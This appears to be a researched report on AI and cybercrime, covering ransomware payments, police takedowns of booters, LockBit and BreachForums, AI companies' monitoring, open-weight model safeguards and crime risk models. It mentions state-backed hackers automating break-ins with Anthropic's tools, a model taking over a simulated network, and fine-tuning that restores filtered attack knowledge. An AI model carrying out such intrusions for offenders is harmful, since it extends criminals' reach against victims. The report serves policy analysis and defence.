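Ransomware gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025, but Chainalysis's first count of payments was almost the same as its first count for 2024, $813 million. Gangs therefore received about a third less per claimed attack. The share of victims who paid fell to 28 per cent, a record low. Corsin Carmichael, founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch, concluded that attackers were "working harder for diminishing returns", according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The figure for payments per claimed attack may exaggerate the decline, because gangs mainly publicise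 victims who have not paid. If more victims refuse, claimed attacks can rise even when real attacks do not.

Ransom payments had grown rapidly before this. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, found that American financial institutions reported more than $2.1 billion in ransom payments from 2022 to 2024, compared with about $2.4 billion over the previous nine years. Reported payments peaked at $1.1 billion in 2023.

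Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, has seen a similar fall in its own cases. Its *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19 per cent of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 36 per cent two years earlier. Where attackers had stolen data without locking it, 15 per cent paid. Veeam, which owns Coveware, sells backup software and so benefits when companies restore their files instead of paying. Coveware acknowledges that its cases are not a representative sample.

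A victim whose files are locked can test the key straight away, but nobody can prove that a criminal has deleted every copy of stolen data. Gangs' move from locking data to stealing it may therefore explain part of the fall in Coveware's figures. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete after victims paid. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that somebody apparently paid to have the records deleted, but a second gang had samples and continued the extortion.

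This distrust should be a particular problem for offenders who use AI to work alone. Negotiators can study an established gang's record, such as whether its decryption keys work, but a newcomer has no record. Attackers working alone or in small groups made up 17 per cent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13 per cent in the first. If AI leads to many more of them, victims will have even less reason to believe any promise to delete data.

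Even so, attacking many smaller companies can be profitable. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang attacked record numbers of mid-sized companies in the summer of 2025. The gang's demands were lower, but its victims paid more often than average. AI would make this approach cheaper, although each payment still requires a negotiation.

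The largest payments went to a gang called Silent Ransom, which stole confidential files from prominent law firms. These payments were the main reason the average payment in Coveware's data nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.9 million, even though the median fell by half to $150,000. The gang's members telephoned staff while posing as IT support, and some walked into the offices and talked their way onto a computer. AI can imitate a voice on the telephone, but a person still had to make the office visits.

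### Running short of victims

Even a group that could launder unlimited amounts of money would eventually have to compete for victims. Florêncio and Herley compare this competition to a commons, such as a fishery that anyone can enter. Newcomers keep arriving until the average return is no better than what they could get elsewhere.

Suppose fraudsters in one market can take $4 million a month in total, and each needs $4,000 a month to cover costs and lost wages. The market can then support 1,000 fraudsters. If AI halves what each one needs, the market can support 2,000, who each earn half as much. The total stolen does not change, but people receive many more fraudulent messages.

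The total would fall if the extra messages made people more careful. Forum members already blame AI for making romance-fraud victims harder to find and more suspicious, and some speculate that the volume of fraud is using up the supply of new victims in other schemes too. Hughes and colleagues think some illegal businesses could become unprofitable, or support only a few people.

Herley's earlier calculation about unpromising targets suggests that the total would rise if AI made it worthwhile for fraudsters to approach people they now ignore. Losses reported to the FBI were still growing by about a quarter a year in 2025, so online crime as a whole was evidently not saturated, though some schemes may be.

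### Crimes that need no payment

A criminal who fails to collect a ransom can still do enormous harm. The Record puts the economic damage from the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover at more than $2.5 billion, about three times the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced from all victims that year. When a smaller share of victims pay, criminals have less to gain from the next attack, but that doesn't undo the losses at a factory that has already stopped production.

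The difficulty of cashing out offers no protection against offenders who do not want money, such as a saboteur who wants to stop machines or a terrorist who wants to kill people. Florêncio and Herley suggested that hackers' turn from sport to profit was good news, because banks have had centuries of practice at resisting thieves. They argued that stealing money and getting away with it is much harder than "simply smashing things up". An AI agent that can break into a network is therefore more dangerous in the hands of someone with a grudge than ransomware gangs' income would suggest. Coveware has noticed that some lone attackers seek notoriety or a political effect as well as money, and refusing to pay will not necessarily discourage them.

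Harassment is much more common than sabotage or terrorism, and Hughes and colleagues consider AI's role in it a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a former partner has what they wanted as soon as they post it. They don't need a money mule, and the victim doesn't have to believe or agree to anything.

Some people do sell such images. In 2023 one forum member offered them for $1 each, or 90 for $75. That seller had to find customers and collect payment, but the sums were too small to need much laundering. In early 2026 users of xAI's Grok could make sexualised images of real people with a mainstream product, without needing a seller. Banks have no chance to stop harassers who make their own images, so stopping them depends much more on safeguards and on the platforms where the images appear.

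## Whether police, courts and companies can keep up

Suppose a fraudster abroad takes $1,000 from each of 1,000 people. The total is $1 million, but if the victims are spread evenly across 200 police forces' areas, each force sees about five cases and $5,000 in losses, which is rarely enough to justify an international investigation. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* reports that AI-enabled crimes can reach millions of people at once, while local police have the training and money to pursue only one case at a time.

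Borders slow the police down further. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that closing a criminal website takes evidence, legal procedure and paperwork, but its owner can set up a new one within hours or days. Courts take longer still. In September 2016 police arrested two men in Israel over a website that sold online attacks, and about three years later their case was apparently still open (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, *Booting the Booters*).

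### The chance of being caught

The best-known estimates of how often cybercrime leads to arrest or prosecution are American and older than ChatGPT. *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), by the Washington think tank Third Way, estimated that arrests amounted to less than 1 per cent of the malicious cyber incidents reported to the federal government. Third Way's *Readers guide to understanding the US cyber enforcement architecture and budget* puts the figure at 3 in 1,000. The World Economic Forum's *Fighting cybercrime* (2019) put the chance of a successful investigation and prosecution at 0.05 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for violent crime. Third Way's 3 in 1,000 and the Forum's 0.05 per cent would agree if victims reported about one incident in six.

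Police have an advantage in solving violent crime because the victim has often seen the attacker, so theft is a fairer comparison for online crime. In Ehrlich's figures for 1991, only one larceny in five hundred led to state prison. Police arrest far more thieves than courts imprison, so an online offender is probably still safer than a thief, but the difference is much smaller than the difference between online and violent offenders.

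An offender's risk of arrest is higher than the risk per crime. If 1,000 offenders commit 100 crimes each and the police arrest 300 of them, arrests equal 0.3 per cent of crimes but 30 per cent of offenders. If AI lets each offender commit 1,000 crimes and the police still arrest 300 people, arrests fall to 0.03 per cent of crimes. Each offender still faces a 30 per cent risk of arrest but can steal ten times as much. Longer sentences would do little to offset this, because the certainty of arrest deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

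### Safe havens

Some offenders face hardly any risk of punishment because of where they live. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues note in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* that ransomware attackers often live in countries that are unlikely to prosecute them. Many of these countries have not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that gives its members a common legal framework for prosecuting cybercrime.

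In May 2024 Western authorities named the Russian citizen Dmitry Khoroshev as the administrator of LockBit, a group that rents out ransomware, and imposed sanctions on him. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, reports a $10 million reward for his capture. LockBit still released a new version of its software in September 2025.

This protection usually has conditions. *Inside LockBit* (2025) analyses negotiation records and finds that the LockBit group did not want to interfere with Russian victims. In May 2026 an English-language forum for stolen data banned its members from attacking Russia and several other former Soviet states. KELA's *The BreachForums Succession Wars* (2026) describes such bans as a long-standing custom of Russian cybercrime. Protection can also depend on whom an offender knows. Recorded Future (2025) found ransomware criminals who relied on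 political connections, and others who complained that the police pursued people selectively.

AI could make existing safe havens more useful to criminals. A gang in a haven may need partners abroad, for example to talk to victims in their own language, and the police can arrest those partners. If an AI agent talked to the victims instead, the police could arrest fewer members of the gang. The gang would still need money mules in countries where banks and police cooperate.

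### Attack-for-hire websites

Because arrests are difficult, police often seize websites and servers instead. The best evidence on how well this works concerns "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and the police believe most customers are minors. Many customers use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games.

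Researchers can count these attacks. Collier and colleagues used a worldwide network of sensors to estimate how far attacks fell below their expected level at various times between 2016 and 2019. Vu and colleagues studied two later operations. The last column of the table shows each fall multiplied by its duration, so a 50 per cent fall lasting four weeks would count as two weeks without attacks.

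| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent weeks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close one large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three people, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
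| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | Little or none | n/a | About 0 |

By this measure, the most effective event was a forum owner's decision, after a phone call with an FBI agent, to stop hosting the market. That removed the place where buyers found sellers, whereas when a single booter was closed, its customers could switch to another.

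Collier and colleagues looked for unusual falls in attacks before looking for events that matched them, so some matches could be coincidences. They also found no consistent effect from court cases. But the pattern across countries suggests that the April 2018 closure had a real effect. Attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, though not significantly in Russia, which is reluctant to extradite suspects. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues independently found that the FBI's 2018 operation reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

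In December 2022 police closed 48 booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before. The number of attacks still recovered within about six weeks, probably because customers found new booters or other ways to attack.

These figures suggest that rebuilding a booter's website faster would not help its owner much. If a booter earns $2,000 a week and its income is proportional to its number of visitors, a day offline costs the owner about $286, but an 85 per cent fall in visitors costs $1,700 every week. An AI system that rebuilt the website instantly would save the owner only the $286.

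AI could matter much more if it replaced the website. Vu and colleagues say it would be a significant success for the police to turn these attacks from a mass market into a problem of skilled individuals. But if an AI agent supplied the skill, each customer could carry out attacks without the website, and the police would have no website to seize.

One of the cheapest measures, costing a few thousand pounds, was aimed at customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that told people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster. Attacks on British targets began rising again soon after the campaign ended. An AI company could give the same warning to anyone who asks its chatbot for help with an attack.

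### LockBit after the police

In February 2024 police from several countries took over LockBit's systems and seized 34 servers and about 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. In May the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reported that monthly LockBit attacks in the United Kingdom had fallen by 73 per cent.

An agency has an interest in reporting its own success, but a private count also shows a large fall in the number of victims LockBit claimed. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* found that the group claimed 154 victims between its relaunch in late February and mid-May, compared with 268 in the same period of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 were recycled from older attacks. Excluding those 48, the fall was about 60 per cent.

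The operation also seems to have hurt the group's affiliates. Of the 194 affiliates before the takedown, 119 negotiated with victims, and The Hacker News (2024) reported that 39 of those had apparently never received any money. That leaves 80 who had been paid, or 41 per cent of all affiliates. In May 2025 an intruder published records from LockBit's new system covering a little over four months. Gray and colleagues found from these records that only 10 of its 75 affiliates, or 13 per cent, had received a ransom. One payment of $2.1 million made up 86 per cent of the total ransom.

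The police operation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The earlier affiliates had much longer to collect a ransom, and victims everywhere had since become less willing to pay. Gray and colleagues emphasise a steeper fall, from 54 to 11.5 per cent, but they compare a share of affiliates with a share of attacks.

LockBit has since partly recovered. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 163 victims on LockBit's website in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest total of any group, though some of the claims may be false. This was about 8 per cent of all claimed victims, compared with 20 to 30 per cent before the takedown. Americans used to make up more than half of LockBit's victims and now make up about a fifth. If the group is avoiding countries that pursue it, enforcement has protected Americans partly by shifting attacks to people elsewhere.

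*Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, recommends separating an intervention's effect on one group from its effect on ransomware as a whole. The police operation against LockBit seriously damaged that group, but all ransomware groups together claimed 2,122 victims in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as two years earlier. The total might have been higher without the operation. A British official involved in it told Computer Weekly that attacks had been accelerating beforehand and then levelled off, partly because of other police operations and greater awareness.

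LockBit got its website back online within a week without needing AI, but it had more trouble winning back capable affiliates. AI agents could ease that problem by doing the affiliates' work. LockBit normally receives 20 per cent of each ransom, so a group that used agents to carry out its own attacks could keep five times as much and would not need to earn other criminals' trust.

Meurs and colleagues examined 29 interventions against ransomware groups. Of the 17 groups that were active when the intervention happened, eight continued, seven stopped and two adopted a new name. Those that continued typically had fewer victims afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted 70 days, so some of the seven might have stopped anyway. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. That advice would become more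 important if AI helped groups recover faster, because the benefit of each intervention would end sooner.

### Forums that come back

In January 2022, British police arrested the founder of RaidForums, a forum where criminals traded stolen data. BreachForums replaced the site a week after it went offline. Sophos' *Taking the shine off BreachForums* gives the dates of the later closures and returns.

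| What preceded the closure | Went offline | Returned or replaced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest of RaidForums' founder | 25 February 2022 | 4 March 2022 | 7 days |
| Arrest of BreachForums' founder | 21 March 2023 | 12 June 2023 | 83 days |
| Seizure of web addresses | 15 May 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 14 days |
| Unknown | 28 April 2025 | 4 June 2025 | 37 days |

The FBI seized BreachForums' web addresses again in October 2025. By June 2026, three rival successors were competing for its members, and one claimed to have imported about 324,000 old accounts. Copying accounts helps a forum recover because members can return without starting again. AI could make the technical work easier and let fewer people run a forum, but it cannot determine which successor deserves trust.

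KELA concludes that the split spread the risk without reducing it. But the rivals published what they said were each other's real names, which could help investigators. Members had already suspected that the 2024 forum was a police trap. The NCA has deliberately encouraged this kind of suspicion by setting up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. AI would make convincing decoys easier to build, so it could help police create distrust as well as help criminals rebuild.

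### AI companies as guardians

An AI company can see a crime from the offender's side. In the example of the fraudster with 1,000 victims, each police force sees five of them. If the fraudster used one chatbot account to write to all 1,000, the company has every conversation. It can refuse to help, ban the account or report it to the police.

According to Axios, Anthropic announced that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its tools in September 2025 to automate break-ins at large companies and foreign governments. The case shows that a company can recognise a sophisticated operation, but Anthropic did so after the hackers had broken into some of their targets.

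An AI company's logs may also help in court. Victims often lack the records a prosecution needs, according to TechTarget, but a log could show what a user asked for, which is good evidence of intent. Other companies' records have led police to offenders. Vu and colleagues mention a booter operator arrested in 2018 after being traced through his account at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and a linked Google account. However, a log identifies only an account, and the person using it may have bought access under somebody else's name.

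Bans are more effective when they come quickly. If a company takes ten days to detect an offender who needs one day to open a new account, the offender can work about 91 per cent of the time. If detection takes one day, this falls to 50 per cent.

A user banned by one AI company can also go to a competitor. In 2022 several internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that its users moved to the messaging service Telegram, then quickly returned when the forum came back. Bans by AI companies will also do little against determined offenders if one capable supplier keeps serving them.

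### Models that no company controls

Open-weight models escape most of this, so their makers have to build any safeguard into the model before releasing it.

Developers could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Even if this made a model only slightly worse at each task, the difference could add up over a long attack.

Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, and filtering lowers the model's chance of completing each one from 90 to 80 per cent. The unfiltered model would complete all ten 35 per cent of the time and the filtered model 11 per cent. If each model could try every step twice, the figures would rise to 90 and 66 per cent. Filtering therefore helps most where failure has consequences, such as alerting the victim. A skilled group could also teach a downloaded model some of the missing material by training it further.

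A company that keeps control of its models could also delay a release until its filters against misuse improve. This would give defenders time to fix their systems, although many would also lack the new model during that time. The delay would achieve little if a competitor released an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Police who use AI

AI could help the police recognize when many small cases are the work of one large offender. The FBI receives about a million complaints of internet crime a year, and reading them at 15 minutes each would take about 140 full-time staff. Software could group complaints that mention the same bank account or use similar wording, so that 1,000 small frauds appear as one large case.

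*AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes how American police already use AI to draft reports and search video, jail calls and social media. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said in September 2026 that AI was helping the bureau identify threats and act on them faster (CBS News, *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*). Neither account shows that AI has made online offenders more likely to be caught. Faster analysis also wouldn't shorten the delays in extradition and the courts.

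The FBI can reduce losses without catching anyone. Under Operation Level Up, which began in 2024, it contacts people while criminals are defrauding them through fake cryptocurrency investments. HSToday reports that the FBI has warned more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by more than $500 million, about $60,000 a person. The saving is an estimate, since nobody knows how much more each person would have sent. It equals about 6 per cent of the investment fraud losses that Americans reported in 2025 alone. The operation works even if the offender lives in a safe haven, but the FBI has to find each victim before the money is gone.

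China combines prevention with broad police powers. *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, describes rules that require labels on AI-generated content and a national anti-fraud app that helps users check suspicious material. It also reports that police investigated more than 170 cases of AI-generated online rumours in the first half of 2026 and dealt with more than 190 people. It gives no comparable figure for fraud, so these figures are better evidence of how China polices speech than of whether it is containing AI-enabled theft.

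### The cost to privacy and liberty

Tools that help the police find offenders also help them watch everyone else. Watford describes a protest at which a drone, traffic cameras and number-plate readers record the crowd. AI can search hours of such footage in minutes, so the police could identify someone long after the protest. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects AI to give police and prosecutors "a lot more power over us". Critics also worry about hidden bias and about evidence that defendants cannot easily challenge.

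Some police methods intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. RUSI's *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive* reports that police have removed malicious software from victims' devices, often without telling the owners first. Most owners would probably welcome the repair, but the police still entered their computers without asking. Police decoy websites that offer illegal services may also tempt people who would not otherwise have bought them.

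Monitoring chatbots for crime would affect many innocent people. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom one in 10,000 is a criminal, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the criminals and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 9,000 criminals and about 100,000 innocent people. The company could have staff review the conversations before banning anyone, but the staff would then read many innocent users' private questions about their health, marriages or legal troubles. Sending every flagged conversation to the police would be much worse, both for those users and for officers who already have too many cases.

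The ratio of false alarms to real cases is worst for mass violence, the crime for which people might accept the most surveillance. If ten of the 100 million users were planning an attack, the same detector would flag nine of them and the same 100,000 innocent people. It would also miss anyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer. To detect them the same way, a government would have to monitor private computers, including those of people who had never used AI for anything illegal.

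## How risk assessments have weighed the limits

How much monitoring people should accept depends partly on how much crime AI will add. Researchers and police agencies have tried to estimate this since before ChatGPT existed. Their estimates require assumptions about how many people would commit an offence, which step would hinder them, and how banks and the police would respond, but few state these assumptions.

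### Ranking crimes in advance

In February 2019, the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London helped to organise a two-day workshop on AI and future crime. Of the 31 people who attended, fourteen were academics, ten worked in government, policing or defence, and seven came from companies. They looked as far as 15 years ahead.

Working in six groups, they compared possible crimes on four points: the harm done, the criminal's profit (which could be terror or a ruined reputation as well as money), how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. Each group arranged the crimes on a grid with room for one at either end and four in the middle, so only one crime could come top for harm. The organisers averaged the results for 18 categories of crime, put the ratings on a common scale with an average of zero, and combined them:

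severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit).

A fraud that scores 1 on all four points has two sums of 2, so its severity is 2. An attack that scores 2 for harm and 2 for profit, but −2 for achievability and 0 for difficulty of defeat, has a severity of −2. A crime ranked high only if the participants thought it both likely to succeed and damaging.

| Concern | Some of the crimes at this level |
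|---|---|
| High | Fake audio and video of real people, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail |
| Medium | Cyberattacks that learn from their targets, autonomous attack drones, sale of fake AI products |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking, burglary by small robots, fake reviews, forged art and music |

The participants gave low ratings to crimes that could not scale. They accepted that stalking can do terrible damage, but rated the harm of AI-assisted stalking as low because each offender pursues one person. They also gave a low rating to robots that slip through letterboxes to steal keys, since each robot helps to rob one house at a time. They rated blackmail high partly because AI might remove the main limit on it, the work of finding compromising information. That work is worth doing only if the victim will pay more than the search costs, and AI could search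 the emails and social media posts of thousands of people at once.

The ratings of how hard each crime would be to defeat reflected some institutional limits. The participants thought driverless vehicles would be relatively easy to stop, because barriers work whether or not anyone is driving. They thought blackmail would be hard to stop, because victims are reluctant to report it. But the participants did not rate cashing out separately, and the organisers did not ask how many people would want to commit each crime, so the ranking did not directly account for conscience or reputation.

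The high rankings for fake audio and video and for tailored phishing still look right, since offenders now use both. The participants were less sure that anyone could carry out cyberattacks that learn from their targets. In 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody was defending the network.

The workshop's low ranking of crimes against individuals has proved the least accurate. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a former partner may harm only one person, but if a popular product makes such images, thousands of people can each do the same. The workshop's list had no separate category for crimes that become common because many people each commit them once, not only because of repeat offenders.

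The method also could not represent the fear that the limits will fail only for rare and very severe crimes. Ranks show which crime is worse but not by how much. Taking the smaller of the two sums then pushes an unlikely catastrophe down the list, however many people it would kill.

### Threat and harm in police assessments

Police agencies mostly assess crimes that are already happening, to decide which to tackle first. The *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) draws on thousands of investigations supported by Europol, the EU's police agency. Riehle (2025), in *EU-SOCTA 2025*, describes it as Europol's flagship report, published every four years. Europol calls AI and other new technologies "a catalyst for crime" that increases the speed, reach and sophistication of criminal operations.

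Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold* has a figure in its headline that does not appear in Europol's own summary of the point. "Tenfold" may be a literal translation of the French verb *décupler*, which can also mean "to increase greatly".

According to Europol, organised crime weakens the social limits on crime. Communities that depend on criminals for income, goods or services come to see criminal business as normal, and people become less willing to report crimes or help the police. The agency also describes brokers who arrange corruption for other criminals, and says that criminals increasingly use corruption to get into computer systems. An offender who bribes an employee for access still depends on another person, even if software does the rest of the work.

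The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) is more useful for judging whether the limits have held, because the NCA assesses threat and harm separately. In its discussion of particular crimes, threat covers offenders' intentions, capabilities and opportunities. Harm is the damage they do. The 2025 columns below cover the year to September 2025.

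| Type of crime | Change in threat, 2024 | Change in threat, 2025 | Change in harm, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | None | None | Increase |
| Fraud | Increase | None | Increase |
| Illicit finance | Increase | Increase | None |
| Drugs | Increase | Increase | Increase |

The NCA found that cybercriminals' overall capabilities did not increase in 2025, although some were more successful at deceiving people than before. Harm rose because of a few very damaging attacks, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, but most ransomware attacks were no more serious than in 2024. This supports the view that the ordinary limits held, at least in 2025.

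This is hard to reconcile with the foreword, in which Graeme Biggar, the director general of the National Crime Agency (NCA), writes that technology is driving "a large-scale transformation" of organised crime. The difference is partly explained by the fact that Biggar means much more than AI. The NCA's examples include social media, custom-built drones and the Starlink satellite connections that kept some fraudsters online after other internet services had cut them off.

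A finding of no change can also hide slow growth. The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated that fraud rose by 7.6 per cent, or 295,000 cases, in the year to September 2025, but the rise was too small to be statistically significant. If fraud grew at that rate every year, it would be 44 per cent higher after five years, even though each annual rise might be too small to distinguish from chance.

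The illicit finance row matters most for the cash-out. The NCA thinks criminals' capabilities and opportunities for laundering money probably increased in 2025, so this limit may be weakening. It also thinks police action slowed the growth, partly by damaging the reputation and relationships of some Russian-speaking laundering networks. The agency therefore treats enforcement as a separate limit, but it does not estimate how much faster laundering would have grown without it.

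AI may already be helping criminals launder money. The National Crime Agency's *SOC Online* reports that offenders have used AI-generated documents to get round identity checks, and that this has facilitated both fraud and money laundering. This is better evidence than the forum discussions, which hardly mentioned AI in connection with laundering, but the agency does not say how many accounts criminals opened this way. It reports only "incremental improvements" in malicious software.

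The same assessment suggests that some social limits are weakening. Offending at a distance probably lowers people's inhibitions, and some young offenders join online networks for status and treat the harm as a game. AI is at most one cause of this weakening, which in the economic model would lower the return a person requires before breaking the law.

The NCA's forecasts are much less reassuring than its account of 2025. The agency thinks it highly likely (80 to 90 per cent) that over the next five years people who sell services to other criminals, online and offline, will increasingly give low-skilled offenders access to AI and other advanced technologies. This could happen even if beginners never learn to get useful results from a chatbot, because a specialist could run the AI and sell them the output. The agency also thinks realistic fakes will probably make juries give less weight to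 genuine video. Some guilty defendants could then be acquitted despite genuine video evidence against them.

### Police who are slow but still effective

A year after its general assessment, Europol looked more closely at online crime in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) and warned of a "velocity gap" between criminals and the police. Criminals can register and use a website that imitates a bank's while investigators are still waiting for help from another country. By the time investigators ask for records, the company that held them has often deleted them. Europol uses the assessment to argue for longer data retention and wider police access, so it has an interest in stressing these obstacles.

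Europol finds that enforcement has made criminal markets less stable. In June 2025 police closed Archetyp Market, a dark-web drug market with more than 600,000 users. Two other large markets then shut down, possibly because their administrators feared they would be next. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had about 64,000 by the end of November. The sellers evidently recovered quickly, but Europol reports that the average market now closes sooner, before it can build up many users, and that mistrust is widespread.

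Fraud also depends on physical equipment. A SIM box holds hundreds of SIM cards, which let criminals send messages and open accounts under numbers that are hard to trace to them. People travel abroad to buy the cards in bulk and carry them to the boxes. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who ran about 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 cards. Customers had used them to create more than 49 million online accounts. AI could write messages for all of those accounts, but someone would still have to buy and move the cards, and Europol notes that police can intercept this supply chain.

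Other steps may be getting easier. Some online banks open accounts so quickly that they struggle to check who their customers are. Fraud centres use voice chatbots to screen potential victims before a person takes over. If the chatbots find three times as many promising victims, the people who take over become the bottleneck unless software can do their work too.

Europol expects AI agents to raise the threat from online fraud "to unprecedented levels" by automating parts of the crime, though it describes their use as still developing. The forecast is harder to assess because Europol does not say which parts the agents would automate. Agents that answered every victim would have a different effect from agents that could also obtain bank accounts.

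### What nobody has counted

These assessments rely on cases in which someone noticed and recorded the use of AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposed a more systematic record in *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025). A new AI Crime Taskforce would collect data from police forces across the country, log how criminal groups use AI, and work with companies and the security services to make it harder for those groups to adopt AI.

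The Alan Turing Institute published its proposal for an AI Crime Taskforce in March 2025 with Lancaster University, whose researcher Joe Burton led the work. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* reports that criminals' use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, phishing, romance fraud and child sexual abuse material. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the taskforce would sit in the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit and the Home Office would pay for it.

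Making adoption harder is most useful while few criminals have adopted the technology. If people copy tools they have seen work for others, stopping an early success could delay many later crimes. Once it is widely known how to make money with AI, other criminals learn very little from the closure of one operation. The proposal was therefore urgent if the researchers were right that adoption was at an early stage. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reported that the NCA had promised to "closely examine" the proposal. The government has since decided to merge the NCA with counter-terrorism policing in a new National Police Service.

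Ten months after the Turing proposal, Maras said in *AI crime* (2026) that "we don't really know" how pervasive AI crime is. Maras, who directs the Center for Cybercrime Studies at John Jay College in New York, points out that countries have no common definition of AI crime, agreed categories or standard way of collecting data. What people know comes mainly from court cases, press releases and news reports.

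Maras divides AI crime into four types, the first three of which come from the criminologist David Wall's classification of cybercrime.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Against the machine | Breaking into a network, or corrupting the data that trains an AI model |
| Using the machine | Fraud with a cloned voice |
| In the machine | Making illegal sexual images |
| By the machine | A crime committed by an autonomous AI system, which Maras treats as a future development |

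A count of AI crimes can depend on the definition used. Suppose police record three cases: a fraudster uses a chatbot to court a victim, a vandal corrupts a company's AI model without using AI, and a salesman takes deposits for an AI trading program that doesn't exist. A count of crimes committed with AI would include only the chatbot fraud. Maras's categories would also include the attack on the company's model, for a total of two. The 2019 workshop counted the sale of fake AI products as well, which would bring the total to three.

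Common definitions would let countries compare their totals, but even a perfect count would show only the share of crimes in which offenders used AI. To learn about the ordinary limits on crime, police would also have to record which steps AI carried out, who did the rest, and what stopped the offender from taking more.

### Multiplying four numbers

Malcolm Murray, who had asked in May 2025 where all the AI-enabled cybercrime was, later helped build models that estimate it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe the work, which the research organisation SaferAI led. The models calculate the expected damage from a type of attack in a year:

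risk = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 actors each make 50 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage. That makes 5,000 attempts, 100 successes and $10 million of damage a year. If AI raises each factor by half, 150 actors each make 75 attempts, 3 per cent succeed, and each success does $150,000 of damage. These four moderate increases together raise the annual damage to about $51 million, roughly five times as much.

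Murray and colleagues applied this to nine scenarios. They graded offenders from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states on their most important operations). The last column shows whether they estimated a higher or lower risk with the best AI of October 2025 than with no useful AI.

| Grade of offender | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business email | Higher |
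| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding an organisation with internet traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

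Researchers estimated an attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and assuming that the attacker must complete every step. If an attack has four steps and each works half the time, one attempt in 16 succeeds. Raising any one step's success rate to 75 per cent increases the overall chance by half, to about one in 11.

They first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using past incidents, industry data and expert advice. Then they asked how it would change if offenders had a model able to solve a particular hacking task. The tasks came from Cybench, a test made up of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a test that uses 40 real software flaws.

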